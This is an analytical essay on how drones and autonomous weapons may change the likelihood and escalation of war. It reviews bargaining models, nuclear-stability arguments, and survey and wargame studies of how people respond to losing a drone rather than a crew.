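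A simple calculation gives the amount of fear needed to start a war this way. Suppose a state prefers peace to any war. A war that it starts costs it *F*, and a war that its rival starts costs it *S*, which is larger because the rival destroys some of its forces on the ground. If the state thinks that the rival will attack with probability *q*, waiting costs it *qS* on average. It strikes first if

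*q* > *F*/*S*

If *F* is 0.18 and *S* is 0.2, the state strikes only when it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If striking first would save most of its machines and *F* is 0.08, it strikes when it is more than 40 percent sure. The rival makes the same calculation, and each side's *q* rises because it knows the other is tempted to strike.

Cheapness alone does not create this danger, because if robots halve both *F* and *S*, the ratio stays the same. The danger depends on how much a force loses by being hit first, and Haas considers that loss avoidable. An army can scatter a thousand small drones among a hundred trucks, which leaves an attacker no single target worth starting a war to destroy. Aircraft, warships and the few sites where an army programs its machines are more exposed. Altmann and Sauer estimate that small drones carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive,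 but that is enough to damage a parked aircraft or a radar antenna, or to kill a political leader. The pressure to strike first is therefore strongest when cheap drones threaten expensive targets, and weaker when both sides depend on drones alone.

### Forces that react faster than people

Altmann and Sauer's best-known scenario is an accident between two autonomous swarms operating close to each other in a crisis. To survive, each swarm must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. One mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires or moves suddenly, and the other side's software treats this as an attack. The armies cannot test for this interaction in advance because neither has the other's software.

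Programs written independently of each other have already produced absurd results when they interacted. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. On May 6, 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, and emergency rules then paused trading. Altmann and Sauer stress that nobody has the authority to pause two armies. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and people used that time to check whether the warnings were real.

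Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an extreme version in which leaders write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets to look tough. One violation sets off a counterattack, which crosses another line, and the conflict grows into a world war. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it adds a political reason why leaders might not switch the machines off, which is that loosening the rules would make them look weak.

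Kempkey and colleagues put the same concern into a formula for a small war that draws in great powers:

chance of great-power war = rate of small wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

They do not put numbers into it. No Cold War proxy war grew into a war between the superpowers, and they think this was partly because leaders had hours to decide. Automation that shortens this time would make de-escalation less likely.

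Altmann and Sauer grant that the accident requires both sides to have autonomous swarms. Both must also have allowed their machines to fire without approval, and the machines must be within reach of each other. The comparison with share prices also has a weakness, because drones take time to fly, while prices can change as fast as a computer can calculate. At 150 kilometers per hour, a drone needs four minutes to cover 10 kilometers. Two swarms might destroy each other before anyone could react, but a second wave or an attack on a city would take longer and would usually need an order. By then the losses might be mostly machines, and whether the fight grew would depend on how leaders interpreted it.

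Haas describes a slower kind of accident that this objection does not cover. An autonomous aircraft deep in enemy airspace could be out of contact for twelve hours or more, and it might still attack if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire in that time. Submarines already pose a similar risk, though not over the enemy's home territory. Haas also notes that unreliable control may make leaders more careful. In what Schelling called "a threat that leaves something to chance," both sides back away from a crisis because neither can be sure of controlling it.

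### Strength that lies in software

Armies have long judged each other partly by counting tanks, ships and aircraft, but counting works badly for autonomous weapons because two drones that look the same may differ greatly in capability. Altmann and Sauer point out that a single software setting may be all that separates a remotely operated weapon from an autonomous one. An update can therefore change a whole force overnight. A state that reveals its software to impress a rival also helps the rival defeat it.

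This adds a second kind of ignorance to the bargaining model. The earlier examples had a state that did not know its rival's costs. Now suppose the two sides disagree about who would win. A thinks that it would win with probability *pA*, and B thinks that A would win with probability *pB*. A accepts nothing below *pA* − *cA*, and B concedes nothing above *pB* + *cB*. No settlement satisfies both if

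*pA* − *pB* > *cA* + *cB*

If war costs each side 0.2, their estimates of one side's chance of winning must differ by more than 40 percentage points before peace becomes impossible. If robots cut each side's cost to 0.05, a difference of just over 10 points is enough. Equal cuts in cost therefore make war more likely when these estimates differ, although they had no effect when only costs were uncertain. Lower costs leave less room for error, and software makes errors more common.

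Such errors may be most common when a weapon is new. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes an early period of hype, when people overestimate how well a technology works. Later there may be a "trust gap", when they underestimate it. He applies the idea to nuclear systems, but two governments that each believed the hype about their own robots would also fit the formula above.

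Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious. The formula predicts war only if both sides are optimistic. If each suspects that the other has better software, *pA* is lower than *pB* and the bargaining range grows. Foreign armies have also learned a good deal from combat in Ukraine about what current drones can do, though each software update makes some of that knowledge outdated.

### The nuclear link

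A state losing to robots may turn to nuclear weapons sooner. In a talk reported by Sullivan in *NTI Seminar*, Horowitz observed that a force fighting at machine speed can win faster but also lose faster. Leaders who expect to lose within days may fear having no time to make decisions. They might then plan to launch nuclear weapons as soon as sensors indicate an attack, or authorize field commanders in advance to use them, and either step makes a mistake more dangerous.

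The condition is a large gap between the two sides' conventional forces. Pakistan, for example, has indicated that it might use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional defeat. Horowitz replies that nuclear states have always planned for such defeats, so a faster one would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Cheap robots could also narrow the gap. A weaker nuclear state that can stop tanks with drones has less need to threaten a nuclear strike.

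Robots might also threaten nuclear forces. A state deters a nuclear attack if it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive to strike back. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged Russian long-range bombers at their bases. Altmann and Sauer had earlier warned that swarms could attack launchers, command systems, antennas and air intakes. They think the possibility of such an attack would increase distrust, even if the attacker had little confidence that it could disarm its enemy.

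Disarming an enemy completely is very hard, and a single surviving nuclear weapon could destroy a city. If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability *r*, and each attempt is independent, its chance of destroying all *n* is *r* to the power *n*. With a 95 percent chance against each weapon, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying all of 10, a 13 percent chance against 40 and less than 1 percent against 100. Small arsenals are therefore much more exposed than large ones. The calculation understates the attacker's chances if the attempts are not independent, for instance if one breakthrough in tracking exposes every launcher at once. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss that possibility, as well as disabling an enemy's command networks and improving missile defense.

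Horowitz doubts that AI will make tracking good enough. Mobile launchers move after a drone spots them and before a weapon arrives. Underwater drones have small batteries and communicate poorly, so it would take an enormous number of them to follow submarines across an ocean.

An attack on nuclear forces could also be unintended. Haas notes that China's DF-21 missile has nuclear and conventional versions, and that the same organization deploys both. A machine that hunts conventional launchers might destroy nuclear ones, and China's leaders could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike. Horowitz accepts that command systems shared between nuclear and conventional forces complicate his reassuring view.

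Horowitz concludes that a state's confidence in its second strike matters most, and that less confident states are more likely to accept dangerous kinds of automation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the dispute over one such kind, a system that helps ensure retaliation even if a first strike cripples the command network. Supporters argue that an enemy gains nothing from a first strike if retaliation is certain, while opponents answer that such systems will sometimes fail. If Horowitz is right, automatic retaliation will appeal most to the states whose forces seem most threatened by cheap drones.

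### Threats and tripwires

Fearon distinguished two ways a state can show that it will fight, since talk alone does not prove it. It can spend something it will not get back, such as the cost of moving an army, or it can arrange to suffer if it later backs down. A tripwire force does both. It is a group of soldiers, too few to win, stationed where an attack would kill them and push their government into the war. "Bluntly, they can die" was Schelling's explanation of what such troops could do in West Berlin, as quoted in an article in the defense journal War on the Rocks.

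Robots cannot die, and a government can write them off. A robot tripwire might therefore bind its owner to very little.

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) argues that the effect depends on the opponent. As in the bargaining model, a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning times the value of the prize exceeds its cost of war. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and the target thinks the prize is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the threatening state.

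| Situation | Cost of war to the threatening state | It fights if the prize is worth more than | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 40 | 80 | 20% |
| Robots against a weak opponent | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| Robots against a strong opponent | 35 | 70 | 30% |

Against a weak opponent, a state with robots hardly needs to prove that it will fight, because almost any dispute is worth fighting over when the state risks machines instead of soldiers. A strong opponent can still bomb the state's cities, so robots do little to reduce the state's losses, and its threats remain doubtful. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that states will still need tripwires and other costly signals against strong opponents. They also see a drawback against weak ones. Moving robots to a border risks so little that the move no longer shows how much a state cares about the dispute. States may instead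 stake their reputations on particular disputes, which makes it harder to back down and sometimes makes war more likely.

Zegart (2014) goes further, suggesting that cheap threats may coerce better than soldiers on the ground. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* gives her three reasons: drones can keep up a long campaign, they make precise punishment certain, and they change the two sides' relative costs of war. A survey of foreign officers supports part of her case. Her argument is strong for threats that drones can carry out alone, but weaker if the target expects to survive the strikes and doubts that soldiers would follow.

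Coercion also requires a believable promise to stop. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarizes an article by Grieco and Hutto, which finds that armed drones are poor tools for coercing terrorist groups. Constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make resistance more dangerous, but they also make it harder to convey clear threats and assurances of restraint. A group that expects to be hunted whatever it does has no reason to give in. This objection is weaker between states, because governments can negotiate and observe a ceasefire more easily.

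The value of tripwires is in doubt. According to War on the Rocks, declassified documents indicate that Moscow never intended to attack West Berlin, so the garrison's survival does not prove that it deterred anyone. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) advises states to send enough troops to change the local balance of power or not to rely on them for deterrence. If forces deter by being able to stop an attack, robots that can stop one should deter too, although destroying them gives their government less reason to retaliate than killing soldiers would.

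### How machines could make a border safer

The argument that autonomous systems could be stabilizing begins with surveillance. Cheap drones and software that sorts their images could show a government that its neighbor's army is still in its barracks, which lowers *q* in the formula for first strikes. An army that knows the other side is watching also has less hope of surprise. Horowitz adds that detecting missile launches faster could give leaders more time to think. But the same cameras can find targets, so surveillance reassures a government only if it is not too worried about what its rival can see.

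Machines may also be better at stopping an invasion than at carrying one out. In Ukraine, drones have created a kill zone on both sides of the front line, where any movement is deadly. Holding conquered ground still takes infantry, partly because of terrain. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that wheels and tracks limit where ground robots can go, while people can climb, jump and wade. As long as holding ground takes infantry, a state could buy many short-range drones and ground robots without giving its neighbor much reason to fear conquest.

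Defending machines would also not panic. Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, notes that human units usually surrender or withdraw long before they lose the ability to fight, whereas machines could fight to the last one. An attacker could not count on the defense collapsing early. Salinas also sees a danger in using fearless machines to attack, since only its orders would stop a robotic advance.

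A state with such defenses might keep fewer soldiers near its borders, where a large army can frighten a neighbor because it could attack at short notice. CSIS's *Drone Substitutes* proposes that the US Army replace some large overseas garrisons with mixed drone units that can deploy faster. Gadget Review's *Estonia’s Milrem Robotics Wants Robots to Guard NATO’s 2,150-Mile Eastern Front* reports that a German general described a "robotized or automated zone" that would weaken attackers before they reached NATO's main forces, with people still making lethal decisions. Milrem's chief executive says that machines would take the first losses and give leaders time. His company sells the machines, but the argument is sound if leaders use that time.

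How defensive such a zone looks depends largely on the range of its weapons. A drone that flies 15 kilometers threatens an invading column and little else. A loitering munition that flies more than 160 kilometers can stop the same column, but it can also hit airfields and headquarters in a first strike. Neighbors can estimate an aircraft's range from its size and fuel more easily than they can judge its software. If only machines guard a border, Haas warns, an attacker may believe it can destroy them without starting a war.

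## Survey experiments on public support for force without risk to soldiers

Theory predicts that leaders will use force more readily when machines take the risks, partly because the public will object less. When the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down over Bosnia in 1995, his six days in hiding and his rescue became a major news story. The loss of an American Predator drone there that August drew much less attention. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) recounts both incidents, but one pair of cases proves little because the two differed in more than the presence of a pilot. Survey experiments remove the other differences by changing only the weapon in an otherwise identical story.

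### Sending, shooting down and retaliating

For *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, used this design in 2016 to ask about a territorial dispute. It surveyed 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It also surveyed 656 people it calls experts, 48 percent of whom had served in the military. Half of each group read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

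The first question was whether to send the aircraft into the disputed territory, given a 50 percent chance that the other country would shoot them down. The second was whether to shoot down the other country's aircraft there. In the third, the other country had shot down an aircraft from the respondent's country, and the respondent's military proposed shooting down that country's next military plane, crewed or not. The table gives the share of Americans who approved of each action.

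| Action | Drone version | Crewed version |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft into the territory | 52% | 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Retaliate after losing an aircraft | 23% | 64% |

Respondents were much more willing to destroy a machine than to kill a crew, and much less willing to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a crew. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce in a sample of this size.

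The deployment figures are less trustworthy. CNAS writes that support dropped "by 10 percent" when the aircraft had crews, which gives the 42 percent in the table. But it also calls the 27-point shootdown gap "much smaller" than the deployment gap. It describes the deployment gap as statistically significant, yet with about 130 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 12 points. A misprint would explain both problems: if support fell *to* 10 percent, the deployment gap would be 42 points.

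Whether drones make escalation more likely depends on how many people would approve sending crewed aircraft instead. As a rough illustration, if each approval rate were the chance that a government acts, the chance that one side sends a drone, the other shoots it down and the first retaliates would be 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or about 9 percent. For crewed aircraft, it would be about 12 percent if 42 percent would send them, but only 3 percent if 10 percent would. Drones would make the sequence less likely in the first case and about three times as likely in the second. Even if each loss provokes a milder reaction, drones could lead to more escalations by causing many more incidents.

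The experts answered much as the American public did, though the choice of aircraft affected their views on deployment less. Indians were also more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft, but the differences between the two in willingness to shoot one down or retaliate for a loss were too small to rule out chance. Indians were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made Indians more accustomed to such clashes. If so, the restraint Americans showed may be weakest between neighbors with an active territorial dispute, where drone incidents are most likely.

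Restraint may also be weaker among the people who give governments military advice. Across the three groups combined, respondents with military service were more willing than others to retaliate for a lost drone, but not for a lost crew. CNAS thinks these respondents may see the attack itself as hostile even if nobody dies. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has used wargames to test reactions to such losses more directly.

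### Drones in place of pilots and in place of infantry

Uncrewed aircraft can replace pilots, but robotic forces can also replace soldiers on the ground, who face more danger. In an experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, participants read a story in which the United States planned to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and on 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk.

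Both samples modestly preferred drones to paratroopers, but neither clearly preferred drones to crewed aircraft. In the representative sample, the odds of giving a higher rating were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjustment for age, party and similar traits. If half the public backed a drone strike, that would imply that about 42 percent would back sending paratroopers. The Mechanical Turk results imply about 39 percent.

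Respondents expected far fewer American deaths from drones than from paratroopers, but about the same chance of success and the same risk to civilians. Walsh and Schulzke infer that casualty aversion explains the preference for drones over ground troops. Respondents given the drone version had read that no American personnel would be at risk, which could have prompted their answers about casualties. However, the preference also appeared in an experiment without that sentence.

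The similar ratings for drones and crewed aircraft probably reflect decades in which the United States lost few pilots. Danger to the crew affects people's choices when it is explicit. CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016) asked a representative sample of 2,148 Americans to choose between drones, crewed aircraft, either or no strike. Fifty-eight percent chose drones when the enemy had strong air defenses, compared with 23 percent when it had none. The share who wanted no strike hardly changed, so the danger affected the choice of aircraft more than support for an attack.

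Other features of an attack affect support more than the weapon does. Walsh and Schulzke asked people to choose between pairs of attack plans that differed in up to six respects. A high risk to civilians reduced support more than the use of ground troops did, and a better chance of success also had a larger effect than the use of ground troops. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, also found that expected civilian casualties had the strongest influence on Americans' support for a strike, though the type of weapon still mattered. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article on the same experiment, *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, adds that people often accepted much lower odds of success in return for fewer casualties. It warns that governments have an incentive to rely on weapons that look precise and limited, such as drones.

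Americans do not consistently believe that drones have that precision. In the survey with 2,148 respondents, more people chose crewed aircraft (25 percent) than drones (16 percent) only when the risk to civilians was high.

### Small stakes and peaceful alternatives

The experiments most relevant to the threshold for using force vary the stakes as well as the weapon. Walsh and Schulzke wrote twelve versions of the Yemen story, combining three kinds of attack with four goals, and gave each version to about 300 people. The goals were to kill terrorists planning attacks on the United States, to stop missile attacks on oil tankers, to save a friendly government from rebels, and to halt atrocities against minorities.

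For the last three goals, support was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for ground troops than for drones. For counterterrorism the difference was about half as large, and sending troops against terrorists was still more popular than using drones for any other purpose. This pattern fits the bargaining model, in which the same losses matter more when there is less to gain. Walsh and Schulzke consider the overall effect of drones modest, but a 15-point increase could turn 40 percent support into a majority. Their results suggest that this is most likely in wars of choice, which worry critics most.

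Respondents to the larger CNAS survey mostly opposed strikes for a low-value objective, whether drones or crewed aircraft carried them out. CNAS takes this as evidence against the fear that drones make people support conflicts they would otherwise avoid. But the survey compared drones only with crewed aircraft. The two findings are compatible if people care little about whether a machine replaces a pilot on a fairly safe mission but care more about whether it replaces infantry.

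Sarah Kreps and John Kaag, two critics of drone warfare, describe the problem as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about American help for Iraqi troops defending a bridge. Some readers were told that alternatives, such as supplying weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work, and others were told they were not. If drones create moral hazard, people who read about drones should care less about alternatives than those who read about ground troops.

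Good alternatives to force cut support by 10 to 20 percentage points, whether the mission used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. The result counts against the idea that weapons that keep soldiers out of danger make the public indifferent to peaceful options, but the test has two weaknesses. Readers who learned of good alternatives also read that the defense secretary found the decision "difficult", while the others read that it was "easy", so some may have reacted to the official's doubts. The experiment also presented the alternatives to citizens, whereas a leader who can send a drone with little political risk may never look for any.

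### What people infer from the choice of weapon

Changing one word in a story can change several of a reader's assumptions about the conflict. Someone who reads that the government is sending drones may conclude that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, while someone who reads about paratroopers may imagine a safer place or a longer operation. The difference between their answers then no longer measures the effect of the weapon alone. An experiment that avoids this problem has what methodologists call information equivalence.

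McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated and extended the earlier design in three experiments, but led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Participants could therefore learn nothing about the enemy or the stakes from which one was used. Support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

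Some or all of the earlier preference for drones may therefore come from what respondents assumed about the conflict. That weakens the claim that the public supports more force just because its own soldiers are safe. The same doubt applies to the CNAS question about deployment, since a government willing to risk pilots at even odds may seem to have more at stake. It applies less to retaliation, because an enemy that shoots at a crewed aircraft has chosen to endanger people, and a real government would respond to that choice as well as to the deaths.

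The weather story may itself make the danger to troops seem smaller, because a government that bases the decision on the weather apparently thinks troops could do the job at an acceptable risk. The original effect was also small enough to be hard to detect. *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation at Purdue University, reports experiments in which people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported military action more as a result.

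In real conflicts, leaders choose the weapon, and citizens who hear that their government has sent drones will draw conclusions from that choice, as readers of the Yemen story did. A leader benefits from the extra support whatever its cause, so Walsh and Schulzke's results may still be a reasonable guide to how Americans would react to an announcement that drones had been sent. McDonald and Walsh's experiments better test whether removing the risk to soldiers would, by itself, make the same attack in the same dispute more popular. Neither design measures how often leaders would propose an attack.

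In 2022 researchers also tested versions of the Yemen story on 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, and published the results in 2025. Average support on the seven-point scale was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. Poland accounted for much of the difference. In Germany and in one of two Italian samples, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the Europeans who read about drones were also reminded that no military personnel would be at risk. They expected fewer deaths than those who were not reminded, but their support was almost the same, at 4.06. The researchers suggest that casualty aversion may matter less in Europe than in the United States, but the evidence for this is thin. Reading about drones lowered expected deaths by about one point on a seven-point scale and raised support by 0.23. If support rose in proportion, the further half-point drop from the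 reminder should have added about 0.11. With roughly 1,100 people in each group, chance can produce differences of nearly 0.2, so the surveys could not distinguish a rise of 0.11 from none.

A warning that drone strikes had often killed civilians had a clearer effect, lowering support by about twice as much as using drones instead of paratroopers had raised it. A government that emphasizes its own soldiers' safety could therefore lose more support over civilian deaths than it gains.

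### Whether foreign officers believe cheap threats

Public opinion at home also affects whether a rival believes a threat. Zegart's case that cheap threats can coerce rests partly on her 2015–2017 survey of 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military schools, the National Defense University and the Naval War College. She concluded that costly signals were less credible than theorists had assumed and that states could use drones to show resolve in other ways. According to Stanford FSI, her reason is that in a long war, a state shows its resolve more by keeping up the fight than by starting it.

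The officers are a better sample than the public for this question, because officers advise the governments that receive such threats. But they answered in a classroom, and they came from countries whose officers the United States was willing to train. Zegart also asked about a future generation of drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, and she limits her claim to states with armed drones that confront states without them. Most of the officers expected no more than 50 countries to have armed drones within a decade. Small attack drones have since become so cheap that few opponents need to go without them, although a force of FPV drones cannot wage a similar air campaign in return against a distant attacker.

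### Support for weapons that select their own targets

Remote operation already protects the attacker's soldiers, so any difference in public support between remotely operated and autonomous weapons must come mainly from other concerns, such as who decides to kill and how often the machine makes mistakes.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares attitudes to six military uses of AI in nine countries. Fully autonomous lethal use had the least support in every country, and support fell most when a machine both used lethal force and acted without human oversight. Even so, average support for fully autonomous lethal use was at or above the midpoint of the scale in every country except the United Kingdom.

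Public support also depends on how likely the weapons are to hit the wrong target. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied information about this risk. People in all four countries responded to it in similar ways, although support was higher in China than elsewhere. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which suggests that earlier surveys did not find support merely because they used terrorists as targets. Public opposition may shrink if the weapons become more accurate, so governments that want to limit them cannot count on public distaste to maintain the limit.

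Autonomy may also change who gets the blame for mistakes. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with representative American samples. The more autonomous a system was, the less people blamed its military operator when a mistake killed civilians. If leaders also escape blame, autonomy would remove a political risk that remote operation leaves in place. The experiments measured blame for operators, though, and people might instead blame the officials who approved the weapon.

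Fear of rivals may increase support further. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, found that people who saw more competition from other countries were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons. This correlation does not show which attitude came first, but it fits the expectation that governments will find it easier to relax human control during an arms race.

### From opinions to decisions

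A shift of ten points in public support matters only if opinion is closely divided and leaders care about it. More than 70 percent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so the Bush administration did not need drones to gain public support. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that the choice of weapon would rarely decide whether the United States goes to war. Leaders can also act without majority support. But Lin-Greenberg found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force.

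Leaders' beliefs about the public may matter more than the public's actual views. Walsh and Schulzke cite research by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, who found that policymakers widely regard Americans as unable to tolerate casualties, although polls give only mixed support for this. A president who holds that belief might reject a ground raid that the public would have accepted and approve a drone strike instead. Drones would then lower the threshold for using force even if experiments on citizens found no effect.

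The scenarios are also very different from robotic ground combat. Nearly all describe an air strike or an incident between aircraft, and none involves an armed ground robot attacking infantry. The enemies in the Yemen and Iraq scenarios have little ability to strike the United States, and respondents might feel differently about sending machines against a state that could retaliate with missiles. Most of the American experiments took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many people knew little about drones. In the 2015 survey of 2,148 Americans, 54 percent could not identify the Predator as an armed drone, and 21 percent thought that the F-16, a crewed fighter, had no pilot.

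## Wargames on losing a machine instead of a crew

A wargame lets researchers listen to the kind of argument officers and officials have before a government decides how to retaliate, whereas survey respondents answer alone, usually within minutes. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used seven games to test a hypothesis he calls remote-controlled restraint. It holds that a state retaliates less severely for losing a machine than for losing a crew, so a crisis is less likely to escalate when drones replace crewed aircraft on a mission.

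### Seven games with one difference

Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defense or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. An observer took notes on each team's discussion and then asked every team the same questions.

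In the scenario, the United States supports a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbor Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical story in which it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft with similar capabilities, and all four people on board had died.

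| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces into Katunia to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

All four teams that lost a drone responded. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed fighter escorts for future drones, threatened economic sanctions and warned that it would use force next time. A third protested formally, raised its alert level and ordered another reconnaissance flight. The fourth sent aircraft near the disputed region as a show of force.

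Two of the three teams that lost a crew chose to strike Katunian military facilities. The third planned to attack any forces that interfered with a mission to recover the bodies. These teams tried to limit the damage. One picked aircraft hangars because it expected few casualties there, and another chose a single missile site, which an American aircraft could hit without leaving friendly airspace.

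### Why the crew mattered

Lin-Greenberg distinguishes instrumental from emotional reasons for retaliating. Instrumental reasons concern the future, as when a state strikes to destroy the weapons that might hit it again, deter another attack or protect its reputation. Emotional reasons come from anger over a past wrong, which makes people more willing to take risks to avenge it. He expected both to be weaker when a state loses a drone than when it loses a crew.

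The notes support most of this, but not the part about reputation. Participants who had lost a drone worried more than he expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. They also feared escalation, as did most of the teams that had lost a crew. The two groups differed on whether the loss seemed to justify the risk, and one drone team concluded that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

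On one of the teams that had lost a crew, a cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia's behavior did not change. An aviator objected that this would suggest Katunia could shoot down Americans who had not entered its airspace. An Army officer wanted to hit an entire company of missile sites or a command center, arguing that destroying one launcher would not deter anyone. They compromised on the strike on a single site.

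The tone of the discussions differed too. People who had lost a drone joked about it, asking where to bury the survivors and suggesting that Katunia was helping the Air Force retire old equipment. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said the gloves were off. Nobody used words such as "vengeance", which Lin-Greenberg thinks may reflect training in the laws of war. If so, the notes could understate how much anger affected the plans.

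The crew's bodies gave teams a separate reason to escalate. An Air Force officer called recovering them "an automatic choice", and two teams were prepared to send troops into Katunia to do so, although they knew this was dangerous and violated international law. The drone teams treated their wreckage as property, and most decided that the technology in a Predator was not worth a raid.

### What seven short games can establish

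The split is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway. There are 35 ways to choose which three teams lose a crew, so random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance, about 3 percent, of picking those three. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if half of all such teams would propose strikes after losing a drone, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four drone teams did.

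To check the result on a larger sample, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar story to 158 US military officers. They chose from a five-step scale:

1. no action
2. a formal diplomatic protest
3. economic sanctions
4. a show of military force
5. a limited airstrike on the missile site

On average, the officers chose a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Unlike the games, the survey also varied what happened to the pilot. Officers favored a stronger response than for a drone even when the pilot was captured or rescued, so deaths do not fully explain the difference. They seem to consider an attack that endangers a person more serious than an attack on a machine, whatever the outcome.

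Both tests stop at the first response. The games were one-sided, with no team playing Katunia, so nobody learned how it would have reacted to a show of force or an airstrike. Lin-Greenberg chose this design to avoid judging which side had won each exchange. The games therefore measured only willingness to retaliate, which is one step in an escalation. A country that wanted to exploit American restraint might have gone on to shoot down more drones.

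He accepts that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response, especially from a state with few drones. The machine's value may also matter. A Predator cost just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for an MC-12, and participants called the Predator "mostly disposable". One officer said that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special operations forces or carrying out a strike.

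The participants were also all Americans with military experience, whereas civilians, who have to think about voters, usually decide whether to retaliate. If voters care more about dead soldiers than officers do, the gap between the two cases could be wider among politicians. Players may take more risks in a game than they would in a crisis, but this applied to both sets of teams, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. Russia's contrasting reactions to two Turkish shootdowns in 2015, and American restraint after Iran shot down a drone in 2019, suggest that the pattern also holds outside games.

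### More conflicts, but milder ones

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) builds these results into a general theory that drones make states use force more often, but that each use is less likely to grow into a wider conflict. He gives three reasons. Drones collect intelligence that can help governments avoid a dangerous confrontation, a drone attack offends the target's honor less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and leaders react mildly to attacks on their drones.

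Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding rungs to the "escalation ladder", a metaphor in which each rung is a more serious step toward all-out war. A government that once had to choose between protesting and risking a pilot can now send a drone. Its rival can shoot the drone down to show displeasure without killing anyone. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he applies this idea to the 1960 incident in which the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. He thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because both governments could have kept quiet about the incident.

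Extra steps on the escalation ladder can make it easier to start escalating. Lin-Greenberg (2019) had already suggested in *Game of Drones* that states might violate a rival's airspace more often if losing a drone matters little to them. The rival also has less reason to hold its fire. Players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, and the CNAS survey found the same preference. Alnajar, in a critical note on the book, cites a survey in which officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed jet.

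The net effect on violence depends on whether more frequent incidents outweigh milder reactions, and Alnajar's main objection is that the book never works this out. The CNAS figures suggested that they could, and Lin-Greenberg's games do not rule it out. Suppose a government always strikes back after losing a crew but does so only a quarter of the time after losing a drone. At that rate, four drone games would still produce no strikes about one time in three. If rivals also shoot down five drones for every crewed aircraft, drones lead to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 retaliatory strikes for each one that crewed aircraft cause, even before counting any increase in flights. The strikes might be smaller, but the games cannot show this because none of the drone teams proposed one.

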